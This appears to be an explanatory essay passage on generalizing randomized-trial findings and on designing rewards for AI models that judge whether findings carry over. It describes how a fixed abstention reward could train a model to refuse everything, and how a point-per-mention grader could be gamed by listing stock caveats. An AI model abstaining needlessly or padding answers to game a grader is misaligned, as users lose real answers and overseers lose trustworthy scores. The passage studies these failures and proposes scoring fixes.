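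The error from omitting a modifier can be calculated. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) uses a model in which the effect changes in proportion to the missing modifier's level. The error is then the modifier's influence on the effect multiplied by the difference in the modifier's average level between the two populations.

Suppose the model's list includes age but not attendance. In every age group, pupils who attend regularly gain 5 points more from a tutor than the others do. In city A, 80 percent attend regularly, compared with 50 percent in city B. Reweighting by age gives 6.8 points, but the true effect in city B is:

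`6.8 + 5 × (0.5 − 0.8) = 5.3 points`

If the board needs a gain of at least 5 points to justify the cost, the omission doesn't change its decision. Only an attendance gap of more than 36 percentage points would change it.

### How a reward can teach empty caution

If developers do train the judgment itself, they have to decide what a model should earn for declining to answer. Suppose it earns 1 for a correct "carries over" or "does not carry over", 0 for an error and 0.6 for abstaining. If the model has confidence p in the likelier verdict, its expected reward for giving that verdict is:

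`p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p`

If a model earns 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.6 for abstaining, it scores best by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below 0.6. Suppose that early in training it is right 55 percent of the time and can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. On 100 questions, it would earn 55 points by answering and 60 by abstaining every time, so training would push it towards abstaining on everything. It would then stop producing the attempts that training could improve, even if practice would eventually have made it right 90 percent of the time. Abstaining also earns 0.6 whatever reason the model gives, so a generic reason such as "results may differ elsewhere" would earn as much as a specific one.

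Changing the number doesn't solve the problem. With two possible verdicts, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 50 percent. A reward of 0.5 or less never makes abstaining the better choice, and anything higher risks teaching the model to abstain too often. (Questions for which a diagram proves that the data cannot settle the effect are different. There, "cannot be determined" is a correct answer and should earn 1, but it should earn 0 when a formula exists.)

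A proper scoring rule avoids this by asking for a probability. Suppose the model states a probability q that the finding carries over and earns 1 minus the Brier score, or `1 − (q − outcome)²`. If the model's real confidence is p, its expected reward is:

`1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²`

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its real confidence. The table compares the two schemes:

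| Real confidence | Giving a verdict | Abstaining | Stating the real confidence | Always stating 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.753 | 0.750 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.790 | 0.750 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.910 | 0.750 |

A model that always says 50 percent scores 0.75, and any real information raises the score, even if it is only how often findings carry over in general. If 80 percent of them do, saying 80 percent every time scores 0.84 on average, while perfectly distinguishing the findings that carry over from those that don't would score 1. People who use the forecasts can also choose their own thresholds. A school board might act on 60 percent, while a surgeon might want 95.

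Developers already reward models for stating their confidence accurately on other kinds of questions. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that rewarding only right answers encourages models to guess, and describes a method called RLCR that also rewards accurate confidence. Using RLCR for judging whether findings carry over is only a proposal. A model trained this way could still learn the wrong level of confidence if findings carried over more often in its training questions than in the cases people later ask about.

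### Stock caveats and tidy worlds

Scoring rules apply to forecasts, but a board also wants reasons, which a grader has to mark. Suppose raters agree that two differences between the cities matter, and the grader gives a point for each one mentioned. A model that lists 20 stock differences, including those two, earns the same 2 points as a model that names only the two. Training a model on this score would encourage long lists of caveats. Du and colleagues' rubric for differences between populations has a similar weakness, because it gives marks for required elements, which a model could learn to include in every answer.

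The grader could instead subtract half a point each time the model wrongly claims that a difference would change the effect. The long list would then score 2 − 18 × 0.5 = −7. The penalty should not apply when a model mentions uniforms only to explain why they don't matter.

Training on graphs described in words carries another risk. Chen and colleagues' questions describe a hypothetical world "without any unmentioned factors or causal relationships", but a trial report can't rule out unmentioned factors in a real city. A model trained on thousands of such questions might learn to assume that any difference a report leaves out doesn't exist, an error that would have misled officials about the Kenyan HIV programme in Rwanda. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens. Chen and colleagues don't present their model as a general tool for causal inference.

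Developers might reduce the risk by leaving some differences out of the training questions and rewarding the model for asking about them. They could then compare its forecasts for hidden trial sites before and after training. If its scores on graphs described in words rose but its forecasts still didn't beat the no-change baseline, it would have learned how to do the calculation but not when to trust it.
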